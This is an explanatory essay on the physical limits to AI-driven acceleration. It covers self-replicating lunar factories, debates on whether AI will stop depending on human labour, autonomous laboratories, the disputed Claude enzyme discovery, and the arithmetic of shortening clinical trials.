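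A 1980 NASA study imagined a 100-tonne lunar factory that could copy itself. Metzger and colleagues would start with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that can't copy itself, including excavators, small chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. Each generation of equipment would then build a more capable one.

| Generation | What it can produce | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude metals, ceramics, solar cells | Imports complete machines |
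| 2 | Plastics, rubber, some chemicals | Makes crude components, imports the rest |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | Makes 90%, imports the chips |
| 4 | Advanced materials, lithography machines | Makes 95% |
| 5 | Robots, materials on a large scale | Makes 99%, including chips |
| 6 | Everything it needs | Makes 100% |

The second generation's metal is so poor that its machines have to weigh 2.5 times as much as the first generation's, so a copy of the original set would weigh about 19 tonnes. Together, the first set's eight printers make 4 kilograms of parts an hour and have power 70% of the time, so they make about 25 tonnes a year and would take about nine months to make a copy. This assumes printers several times faster than the commercial ones of the time, which could take as long as ten years to make a generation. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting many of the parts instead.

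In the smaller scenario, 12 tonnes of cargo grows into a 156-tonne industry with 60 humanoid robots. In the larger one, 41 tonnes grows into as much as 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. In issue 480 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark estimates that SpaceX's Starship could deliver the cargo for between $1.5 billion and $4.2 billion at list prices. His estimate excludes the cost of developing the machines and paying people on Earth to operate the early robots.

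Chips come late in the sequence because the equipment to make them is heavy and complicated, but the industry can't import them forever. Suppose 100 tonnes of machinery doubles every year, and chips from Earth make up 0.1% of the weight of the new machines. The industry would need 100 kilograms of chips in the first year, about 100 tonnes in the eleventh and more than 100,000 tonnes in the twenty-first. A nearly self-sufficient industry on Earth would also need more and more of whatever it couldn't make as it grew.

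The model measures factories mainly by weight and hourly output, so like Binder's tables it leaves out know-how. It assumes that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines as easily as people do. A single EUV machine weighs roughly 150 tonnes or more, about as much as the whole industry in the smaller scenario. However, Metzger and colleagues plan to start with much simpler chips. A self-sufficient AI might also be able to use older kinds of chip, though it would run fewer copies on the same electricity.

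### Whether the last human jobs would disappear

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra defended her forecast against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance it never happens.

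His main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots also have far less sensitive hands than people, and may run for only an hour or two on a battery and break down within days. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by poor control than by their bodies, in which case progress in AI would help more.

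Lee and Cotra's views on growth are closer than their forecasts suggest. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would reach a total of 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13 and a billion after nearly 17. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. But he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists, whereas Cotra thinks today's robots may already be the start of the trend. Component supply could also slow that growth, and *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) includes it among the factors it examines.

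Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. Ten million robots might replace them if each worked at a person's speed around the clock, which is about four times a person's weekly hours. The robots would need to be reliable. If they lasted two years, nearly 8 million would still be working at the end of the decade, because most would be new. If they lasted a week and nobody could repair them, only about 100,000 would still be working.

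Lee also doubts that AI would have the necessary know-how. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. He could be right, since it took most of a decade to relearn how to make Fogbank. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by experimenting. Her first reply is strong for fabs, where demand for chips gives companies a good reason to automate, but weaker for the thousands of small companies that supply them.

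For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots that could learn many jobs at once, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays together. An AI that needed to master 500 kinds of physical work, with a 99% chance of mastering each by 2036, would have less than a 1% chance of mastering them all if those chances were independent. If one advance in robot control solved most of them together, the chance could be close to 99%. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots acquiring general skills.

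Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation. For most tasks, a cheap specialised robot can do 95% to 99% of the work, and a person can do the rest. The remaining jobs are also scattered across the world, in mines, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces. A company with willing workers has little reason to spend heavily on replacing the last of them. Businesses do seem to behave this way, which would leave AI dependent on people even if robots became very capable.

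Cotra also sees a path that avoids humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee points out that engineers have built aircraft but still can't build a bird. He accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably work something out, but thinks such a new technology could take decades to develop.

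Over the next two to three years, Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids companies make and whether general-purpose robot control keeps advancing. If progress in control stalled, she would push back her forecast for this path. Lee would also watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if their hands were still clumsy, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Rapid progress in specialised robots alone wouldn't change his mind, but Cotra would count any kind of robot that took over more of the supply chain. She would also like researchers to map how many people AI still depends on and track how that number changes.

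## How far AI can speed up laboratory experiments

Robots that could run a chip supply chain could presumably run a laboratory too. For now, people do most experiments by hand, and many experiments also involve waiting for cells, animals or furnaces. Amodei still expects ten times as many discoveries in biology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use a single factor of ten to account for all physical obstacles. Evidence from laboratories can partly test these estimates.

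### The steps of an experiment

Suppose a biologist wants to know what a gene does in human cells, and a materials scientist wants to know whether a new ceramic would work in a battery. The durations below are typical, but they vary a lot between laboratories.

| Step | Gene in human cells | Battery ceramic |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Hours to days | Hours to days |
| Order | 1 to 3 weeks for made-to-order DNA | Days to weeks for pure powders |
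| Make | Up to a week to copy the DNA and insert it into cells | Hours to mix the powders, then hours to days in a furnace |
| Grow | About 3 weeks from one cell to a million | Nothing to grow |
| Measure | Days | Under a day for the structure, about 12 weeks for battery life |
| Repeat | 1 or 2 weeks each time | Days for each new recipe |

Growing the cells takes three weeks because human cells divide about once a day, and a single cell needs 20 doublings to become a million. The battery test takes 12 weeks if the battery has to survive 1,000 cycles, each with an hour of charging and an hour of discharging. Even if design were instant, the biologist would still wait roughly six to eight weeks for a first result.

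Animal experiments take longer. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that researchers studying some diseases learn little until the animals have aged. Diseases such as Alzheimer's develop over decades in people.

### Ways to shorten the waiting

Changing the method could shorten these times. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay published by Asimov Press in reply to Amodei, McCarty looks for faster methods. Biologists usually copy DNA by growing it inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, so 20 doublings take nearly seven hours. A bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides every 9.4 minutes and would need just over three hours for the same number. McCarty thinks that making *E. coli* grow twice as fast, or copying DNA without living cells, would save a day or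 two per experiment.

That wouldn't shorten the three weeks the human cells need. But the biologist could save ten days by starting with 1,000 cells instead of one, if the experiment could tolerate some differences between the cells.

Cheaper materials would let scientists run more experiments at once, although no single experiment would finish sooner. One letter of synthetic DNA cost about $20 in 2000 and about 10 cents in 2024, but McCarty says the price stopped falling around 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, or about $300 of DNA. If an AI proposed 1,000 such proteins, the DNA to test them would cost about $300,000. A hundredfold drop in price would cut that to about $3,000.

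Scientists can also learn more from each experiment. They usually have to destroy cells to see which genes are active in them, so daily measurements over five days require five batches. A group at Caltech has engineered cells that export samples of their own RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes, so one batch can provide all five measurements.

History suggests that even an enormous improvement in one tool doesn't speed up medicine by a similar amount. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, yet an essay by Markov Bio argues that medical progress has hardly accelerated. The essay attributes much of this to biologists' preference for explanations people can understand over models that predict well. Slow steps after sequencing, including clinical trials, probably matter at least as much.

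A laboratory can also speed up by reorganising its work. Capable, a start-up in San Francisco, says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman says that only one of the six parts of the company's system is AI for drug design, and concludes that the speed-up came from the laboratory rather than the AI. That seems right, though a company has more reason to build such a laboratory if AI can supply a new design every day. The 24-hour figure is the company's own, and first-day data can't show effects that take months to appear.

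### An estimate for biomedical research

The most detailed estimate of the overall gain comes from Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2026). In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, they collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below 3 times, or above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive tasks. From the lower group, they estimate that current AI could make both kinds of work about twice as fast. From the higher group, they estimate that future AI could make physical work up to 25 times as fast and cognitive work up to 100 times as fast.

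The high figures come from particular tasks under good conditions. An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as many as a person would finish at half a day each. But the system handled 16 samples at a time, so if it always ran full, each batch took about four and a half hours, roughly as long as a person's single experiment. Nearly all of the gain came from running samples in parallel and working through the night. This helps a chemist with hundreds of recipes to try, but not one who needs each result before choosing the next experiment. In another case, robots made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, which is only 1.7 times as fast.

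Hebenstreit and colleagues apply their estimates to a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of physical work that AI could speed up, and 3 months of biological waiting that it couldn't. Current AI would cut the total to 19.5 months. The future AI would cut it to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, with waiting taking up 3 of those months.

Projects with more waiting would gain less. The table below applies the same estimates to a 100-week project with 20 weeks of fixed biological waiting, 50 weeks of other physical work and 30 weeks of thinking.

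| Scenario | Waiting | Other physical work | Thinking | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | 1 |
| Current AI | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Future AI, thinking only | 20 | 50 | 0.3 | 70.3 | 1.4 |
| Future AI, all work | 20 | 2 | 0.3 | 22.3 | 4.5 |
| Future AI and half the waiting | 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 12.3 | 8.1 |

The project finishes about 4.5 times sooner, although parts of it run 25 and 100 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the 20 weeks of waiting limit the overall speed-up to at most five times. For a tenfold speed-up, scientists would need a different method that cuts the waiting to less than eight weeks. However, Amodei's tenfold figure refers to the number of discoveries, so laboratories could also reach it by running more projects at the same time.

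Hebenstreit and colleagues also apply the hundredfold speed-up for cognitive work to ethics approval and publication, though both consist largely of waiting for other people. A paper takes 199 days on average to go from preprint (an early public version) to journal publication, while a reviewer spends about six hours on each round. If those 199 days stayed the same, the three-year project would take about ten months instead of 3.6. But other scientists can read the preprint straight away, so this delay needn't hold up the next experiment.

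The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about the figures for future AI. All seven who rated experiment design thought the figure for it was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same of the figures for running experiments and generating hypotheses. More found large speed-ups plausible for paperwork such as ethics approval and writing manuscripts. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. One noted that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time, and another that a study of effects after three months has to last three months.

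Eight people are too few to settle the question, and they based their judgments on projects they had already led. None of them has worked with an AI as capable as the one the team describes, so their doubts about hypotheses deserve less weight than their doubts about physical work.

Their projects had taken six years on average, and they attributed 73% of that time to cognitive tasks. Blekhman uses an example in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take only 5% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the 73% also includes data analysis, writing and publication. Estimates of how much time AI could save therefore depend a lot on which tasks people count as thinking.

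### Laboratories that run themselves

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Such laboratories could shorten the 50 weeks of other physical work in the example above. They could also reduce the number of experiments needed, because the software can use each result to choose the next test. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one projection of a 5- to 20-fold gain from this.

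Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, sort these laboratories into four levels. At level 0, robots follow a fixed script. At level 1, they can adjust to small changes but need people's help with anything new. A level 2 laboratory could run whole cycles of experiments in a familiar field with little supervision, and a level 3 laboratory would keep learning and outperform experts in some fields. They described most automation in 2025 as pre-scripted, brittle and limited to particular tasks. Laboratory work is especially hard for robots because it involves transparent containers and precise amounts of liquid.

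The best-known early example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, identified the products from the X-ray patterns and changed the recipe if too little of the target had formed. In 2023, its developers reported in *Nature* that it had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds that they described as new.

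In 2024, a group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds. The calculations used to predict the targets had given each element its own positions in the crystal, but in the real samples different elements probably shared positions at random. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he accepted that people could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the A-Lab had.

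The robots did about 21 syntheses a day, but the software probably misidentified what they had made. Because of such errors, a count of successful experiments can greatly exaggerate how much a laboratory has learned. Better AI might fix this fairly quickly, because the problem is mainly in interpreting the results.

Later systems have had clearer goals. In 2025, Huimin Zhao's group at the University of Illinois reported a robotic system that improves enzymes. Software proposed changes to an enzyme, robots made and tested the new versions, and the results guided the next round. In four rounds over four weeks, testing fewer than 500 versions of each enzyme, the system made one enzyme about 26 times as active under the chosen conditions and another about 16 times as active. An earlier protein laboratory, cited by Hebenstreit and colleagues, took six months to finish its project, partly because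 of shipping delays. Its developers thought two months was realistic with better planning and one to two weeks was possible with continuous operation.

Another 2025 system, at North Carolina State University, makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a flowing liquid. Earlier versions measured the result only after each reaction finished. The new one keeps changing the ingredients and takes a measurement every half second. This gives at least ten times as much data in the same period, although the reactions are no faster.

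The largest published example may be a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They connected the AI model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. In early 2026, they reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The result is self-reported and covers only one protein, so the saving might be smaller for others.

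All three of these later systems could measure progress towards their goal quickly and automatically, and used materials that robots could handle in a standard way. Many experiments don't meet these conditions. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the AI research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his former laboratory. After six months, his team discovered that a chemical from a rubber gasket was interfering with an enzyme. Rodriques argues that, to find the cause, a robot would need to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there. A robot with better cameras might manage this, but its designers would have to anticipate that it might need to look.

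### When a simulation can replace an experiment

Scientists can skip some physical experiments if a computer can predict the result. This has worked well in aircraft design. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767 in the 1980s but only 11 for the later 787, because simulations had ruled out many of the poor ones. Engineers knew the equations for airflow and had decades of wind tunnel measurements to check the simulations against. AlphaFold similarly learned from decades of measured protein structures.

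A simulation can save many experiments without being very accurate. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 possible materials would work. A simulation that keeps 9 of those 10 and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest would leave about 109 to test. If it wrongly kept 10% of the rest, about 1,000 would be left, still a tenfold reduction.

However, a simulation's mistakes can all have the same cause. Ignoring the mixing of atoms affected many of the A-Lab's targets, and testing more materials from the same list wouldn't have corrected the error. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory warns about this problem in general. He asks what would limit science if machines did nearly all computer-based research better and more cheaply than people, and recommends that laboratories keep some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind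 the rest of their work.

Living cells are much harder to simulate than aircraft wings. According to McCarty, biologists often can't predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene until they try it. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% died as newborns, while the rest seemed normal. Several institutes are trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model that could replace many experiments, but McCarty thinks they will first need far better measurements of how real cells change over time.

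Early tests of such models were disappointing. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested seven AI models on predicting how a cell's gene activity changes after scientists alter one or two genes. None beat very simple methods, such as predicting the effect of altering two genes by adding their separate effects. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that more computing alone won't make up for missing data.

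DeBardeleben gives an example of AI producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Agents propose 10,000 materials that might survive an extreme environment, and simulations reduce these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to test two. Proposing 100,000 materials instead wouldn't increase the number tested, although the two tested might be better.

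AI would also become better at choosing what to test, as DeBardeleben acknowledges, but reasoning can't supply measurements that nobody has made. He thinks automated laboratories will help most where researchers can standardise samples and instruments, and less in fields that depend on expeditions, unique observations or large facilities.

Mathematics is an example of how fast research can go without laboratory experiments, because software can both propose a result and check it. One public table lists the largest known examples of one kind of network in 126 categories. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records set between January and 7 October 2026, across 80 of the categories. He cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that AI may not have caused the whole increase.

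A laboratory may also change an experiment proposed by an AI to suit what it has in stock. FutureHouse's Robin system identified a possible treatment for an eye disease that causes blindness. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay noted that the researchers tested it with cells and materials other than those Robin proposed, because the substitutes were easier to get and quicker to use.

### Skill at the bench

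Until robots can do more of this work, AI can help by advising the people who do it. Anthropic says its Claude model scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for people (Buntz, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences with human-level performance at some tasks*, 2025). Biomni, a research agent for biomedicine, found patterns in one dataset in about 40 minutes, but physical experiments are still largely beyond it, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

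Doing an experiment also takes tacit knowledge. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, interviewed 12 scientists who work with their hands in laboratories or outdoors, in fields from nuclear fusion to the study of chimpanzees. The scientists gave three main reasons for not using AI more in this work:

- A mistake could cost too much. A moment's inattention while making a fusion fuel capsule, for example, can ruin months of work.
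- It is hard to use a computer in a clean room or a forest.
- They didn't think AI could match the judgement and touch of an experienced person.

Hou and colleagues add that a model trained on text can't have learned what nobody wrote down, and that even video wouldn't record how a capsule feels when a scientist handles it correctly. A robot with good touch sensors might learn this by practising, as people do.

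When asked to design an ideal assistant, the scientists mostly wanted AI to help in the background by watching over long-running tasks, organising the laboratory's knowledge, monitoring the scientists' own health, scouting field sites and doing chores. Most were thinking of chatbots, so their doubts are better evidence about today's tools than about future robots.

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners. In mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on a set of biology tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with about 7% of the other group.

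The difference was roughly four people against five, so the trial found no significant gain but couldn't rule out a moderate one. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones might help more. Experienced scientists might also benefit more than beginners, because they can tell when advice is wrong.

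### The enzyme system found with Claude

Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in 2026, and its first result shows how much analysis and experiments can differ in speed. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that AI agents had found an unusual group of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The group includes a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, beside a series of repeated DNA sequences. These repeats resemble the ones that led to CRISPR gene editing.

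About 950 agents searched a huge database of DNA for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. If all the agents worked the whole time, they put in about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. So the agents either searched much more thoroughly than an expert would or worked much less efficiently.

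Credit for the discovery is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years but had not yet published. They had used Claude regularly for three of those years and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this information, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations, that its biology team couldn't see them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system.

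Anthropic has published some evidence that Claude worked from the DNA itself. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the agents' records show Claude examining the sequences and recognising the odd repeats, and that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. This supports Anthropic's account of how Claude noticed the pattern, but it doesn't completely rule out that earlier information influenced where the agents looked. Nobody has publicly shown that such information reached the model. If Anthropic is right, AI can find in a day what took specialists much longer, though Mestre's group may have learned far more about the system in its four years.

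Claude spotted a new enzyme system, but people did all the laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic's scientists first looked at data from an infection experiment that another group had published in 2022, so they didn't have to repeat the experiment. They then put the system's repeated DNA into *E. coli* and confirmed that the bacteria copied it into small RNA molecules. They haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. Nobody knows what the system does. Even after biologists learned what CRISPR does, they needed about seven more years to edit genes with it.

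## How far AI can shorten clinical trials

However quickly a laboratory finds a promising drug, doctors still have to test it in patients. In the RAPS figures, successful drugs spend about nine years in trials, whereas Amodei assumes in his forecast that very effective ones could take about one year.

### Where the time goes

A trial has four stages. During start-up, the company writes a plan, obtains ethics approval, signs contracts with hospitals and ships the drug to them. Recruitment is the search for patients who are eligible and willing to take part. During follow-up, patients take the drug and staff record how they do. Finally, statisticians check and analyse the data, and the company writes a report for the regulator.

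Durations vary widely, so the ones below are only illustrative. They add up to 40 months, about the average for Phase 3 in the RAPS figures. Follow-up here counts only the time after the last patient joins, since earlier patients take the drug while recruitment continues.

| Stage | Months | What takes the time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 7 | Contracts, ethics committees, deliveries | Standard contracts, shared reviews |
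| Recruitment | 17 | Finding eligible and willing patients | Fewer patients, more hospitals, better matching |
| Follow-up | 12 | The pace of the disease and the drug | An earlier endpoint |
| Analysis | 4 | Checking data and writing reports | Automation |

Follow-up is the only stage whose length is mostly fixed. AI has made the most visible progress on analysis, which is the shortest stage. A guest from Anthropic said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that the report on a finished trial normally takes about nine weeks to write. For the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, Claude wrote one in five minutes, and a person then took a few days to check it. Saving two months is worthwhile, but it shortens a 40-month trial by only 5%.

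Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, fears that AI will mostly help with easier tasks. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), he says the hard part is opening a trial at hundreds or thousands of sites, negotiating with each and enrolling the patients. AI can already help choose hospitals and match patients to trials, but hospitals still have to find nurses and clinic time, and patients still have to agree to take part.

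### The dispute over one-year trials

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said to Amodei that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that he had made the same point in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then asked him to suppose that trials took a year, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript.

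Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, wrote a reply for Asimov Press titled *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She attributes the one-year figure to Amodei. The words were Patel's, but the idea is fairly close to Amodei's view, because his 2024 essay mentioned delays of about a year from end to end for a drug.

Teslo's main objection is that the argument confuses the chance that a drug works, which is about 10% for drugs entering trials, with the time it takes to find out. Raising the chance of success doesn't by itself shorten a trial, because a company that is certain its drug works still has to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals and wait for the results.

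This is true of a single trial of a given size, but less true of the time it takes to find a treatment for a disease. Suppose companies test five drugs for a disease at a time, each round of trials takes six years, and each drug has a 10% chance of working. The first success then takes nearly 15 years on average. If the chance rises to 30%, it takes about seven, even though each round still takes six years.

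A higher success rate can also make it sensible to prepare for the next trial early. If preparing for Phase 3 costs $20 million and 30% of drugs pass Phase 2, a company that prepares before it has the Phase 2 results wastes $14 million on average. If 80% pass, it wastes $4 million. Many companies would pay that to save six months.

Teslo doubts that AI will reach such success rates without many more early trials. Developers train most drug-related AI on data from cells and animals, which often mislead, and the best data on people come from trials. She therefore distinguishes large trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small early ones, in which researchers learn how the drug and the disease behave in the body. If better AI needs more data from small trials, the speed of those trials limits how fast AI improves. This is a good reason to expect a slow start, but it is weaker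 as a long-run limit because small trials are comparatively quick and companies could run many more of them in parallel.

### What a stronger drug would save

Amodei's best argument is about the size of a drug's effect. Many trials are large because the drug helps only a little, and a small benefit is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between patients. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each of two groups, one taking the drug and the other a placebo:

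n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d.

| Effect (d) | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.4 | 98 |
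| 0.8 | 25 |

Doubling the effect cuts the required number of patients to a quarter. If hospitals recruit at the same rate, recruitment also takes a quarter of the time. The next table applies this to the 40-month trial, and its last column adds faster start-up and analysis.

| Stage | Today | Effect twice as large | Faster paperwork too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Recruitment | 17 | 4 | 4 |
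| Follow-up | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Analysis | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total months | 40 | 27 | 20 |

The trial takes half as long, and follow-up now makes up most of the remaining time. The total would fall from 29 months to 9 with one month of follow-up, as for an antibiotic, but only from 88 months to 68 with five years of follow-up. So a Phase 3 trial of a strong drug could take less than a year if the disease responds quickly, not counting Phases 1 and 2.

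The leukaemia drug imatinib is a good example of how fast a whole clinical programme can go. It was one of the most effective cancer drugs anyone had developed, and it still took almost three years to get from the first patient to approval. Doctors first gave it to patients in June 1998. In the first trial, 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose had their blood counts return to normal, which almost never happened at that stage of treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved imatinib in May 2001, before any large trial had compared it with the existing treatment.

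A reader defending Amodei on the Asimov Press site went further, arguing that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a drug, nobody would need 15 years of studies to know that it worked. That is right for diseases that people don't recover from on their own, because a handful of cures would be convincing. But it doesn't apply to a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy people, since they would look equally well on a placebo for years.

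### Slow diseases

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, in which bones become weak and break easily. Researchers can test drugs on rats with their ovaries removed, and the results predict unusually well how women respond after menopause. About 84% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage development.

She blames the size of the trials. Fractures are fairly rare even in people at high risk, so a Phase 3 trial of an osteoporosis drug typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Cheap and fairly effective drugs already exist, which must also discourage investors. But the example still shows that a good success rate isn't enough to attract companies when trials cost this much.

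A much more effective drug can be tested with fewer patients or in less time. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a hip within three years. Researchers need about 9,600 patients in total to show that a drug prevents 30% of these fractures, but only about 700 if it prevents 90%. With the stronger drug, they could instead recruit 9,600 patients and have an answer after about three months of follow-up, as long as the drug worked at once. Recruiting more patients can therefore shorten a trial when the harm occurs at random, as fractures do.

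Larger trials can't replace waiting when a drug works slowly. A treatment that takes a year to strengthen bone can't prevent many fractures in its first three months, whether 1,000 people take it or 100,000. Ageing is the extreme case, because researchers would have to follow many people for decades to show that a drug extends healthy life, unless they found an earlier sign that reliably predicted the result.

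### Rare and late harms

A small trial may be enough to prove that a drug works but too small to show that it is safe. If a drug seriously harms 1 in 1,000 patients, a trial that gives it to 98 people has only a 9% chance of including even one case. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 people, however effective the drug is.

For a drug that people will take long-term for a condition that isn't life-threatening, international guidelines recommend that about 1,500 people take it before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. A company needs at least a year to meet the last recommendation, plus time to recruit those people and analyse the results.

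The multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab shows why regulators want long trials as well as large ones. It cut relapses by about two-thirds, and the FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one year of results. Three months later, its makers suspended sales because patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. When researchers re-examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials, they found three cases, or about 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months of treatment. The drug returned to the market in 2006 with strict monitoring because its benefits were so large.

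AI might predict some late harms from a drug's structure and its effects on cells. It could also search health records for unexpected illnesses after approval, which would let regulators approve drugs sooner and monitor them more closely. Patients would still be taking the drug before anyone knew its late effects. That risk would be reasonable for a fatal disease, but much harder to justify for a preventive pill taken by millions of healthy people.

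### Measuring an earlier sign

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures. Researchers can shorten follow-up by using a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, researchers testing a drug that lowers cholesterol to prevent heart attacks can measure the change in cholesterol within weeks.

Surrogate endpoints have worked well in trials of HIV drugs. Early trials counted AIDS-related illnesses and deaths. By the late 1990s, researchers had compared enough patients to show that those whose drugs kept the amount of virus in the blood very low were much less likely to fall ill or die. The FDA began to approve HIV drugs based on virus levels at 24 weeks, and to use results at 48 weeks as confirmation. Virus levels were a good surrogate because the virus causes the disease.

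Two drugs for irregular heartbeats improved a surrogate, the number of extra heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress them, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs in about 1,500 patients, all of whom had already responded to one of them with fewer extra beats. After an average of ten months, 63 of the patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo.

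To tell a good surrogate from a bad one, researchers need trials that measured both the early sign and the final outcome, preferably with several kinds of drug. AI could find promising signs that people have missed in old data, but Teslo argues that getting the data is harder. Researchers spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density as a surrogate for fractures, partly because the records were scattered among many companies and nobody had much incentive to pay for work that would benefit every competitor. AI would help little with either problem, though a determined regulator could solve the first by requiring companies to share their data. For diseases with no successful drug, the necessary trials may not exist.

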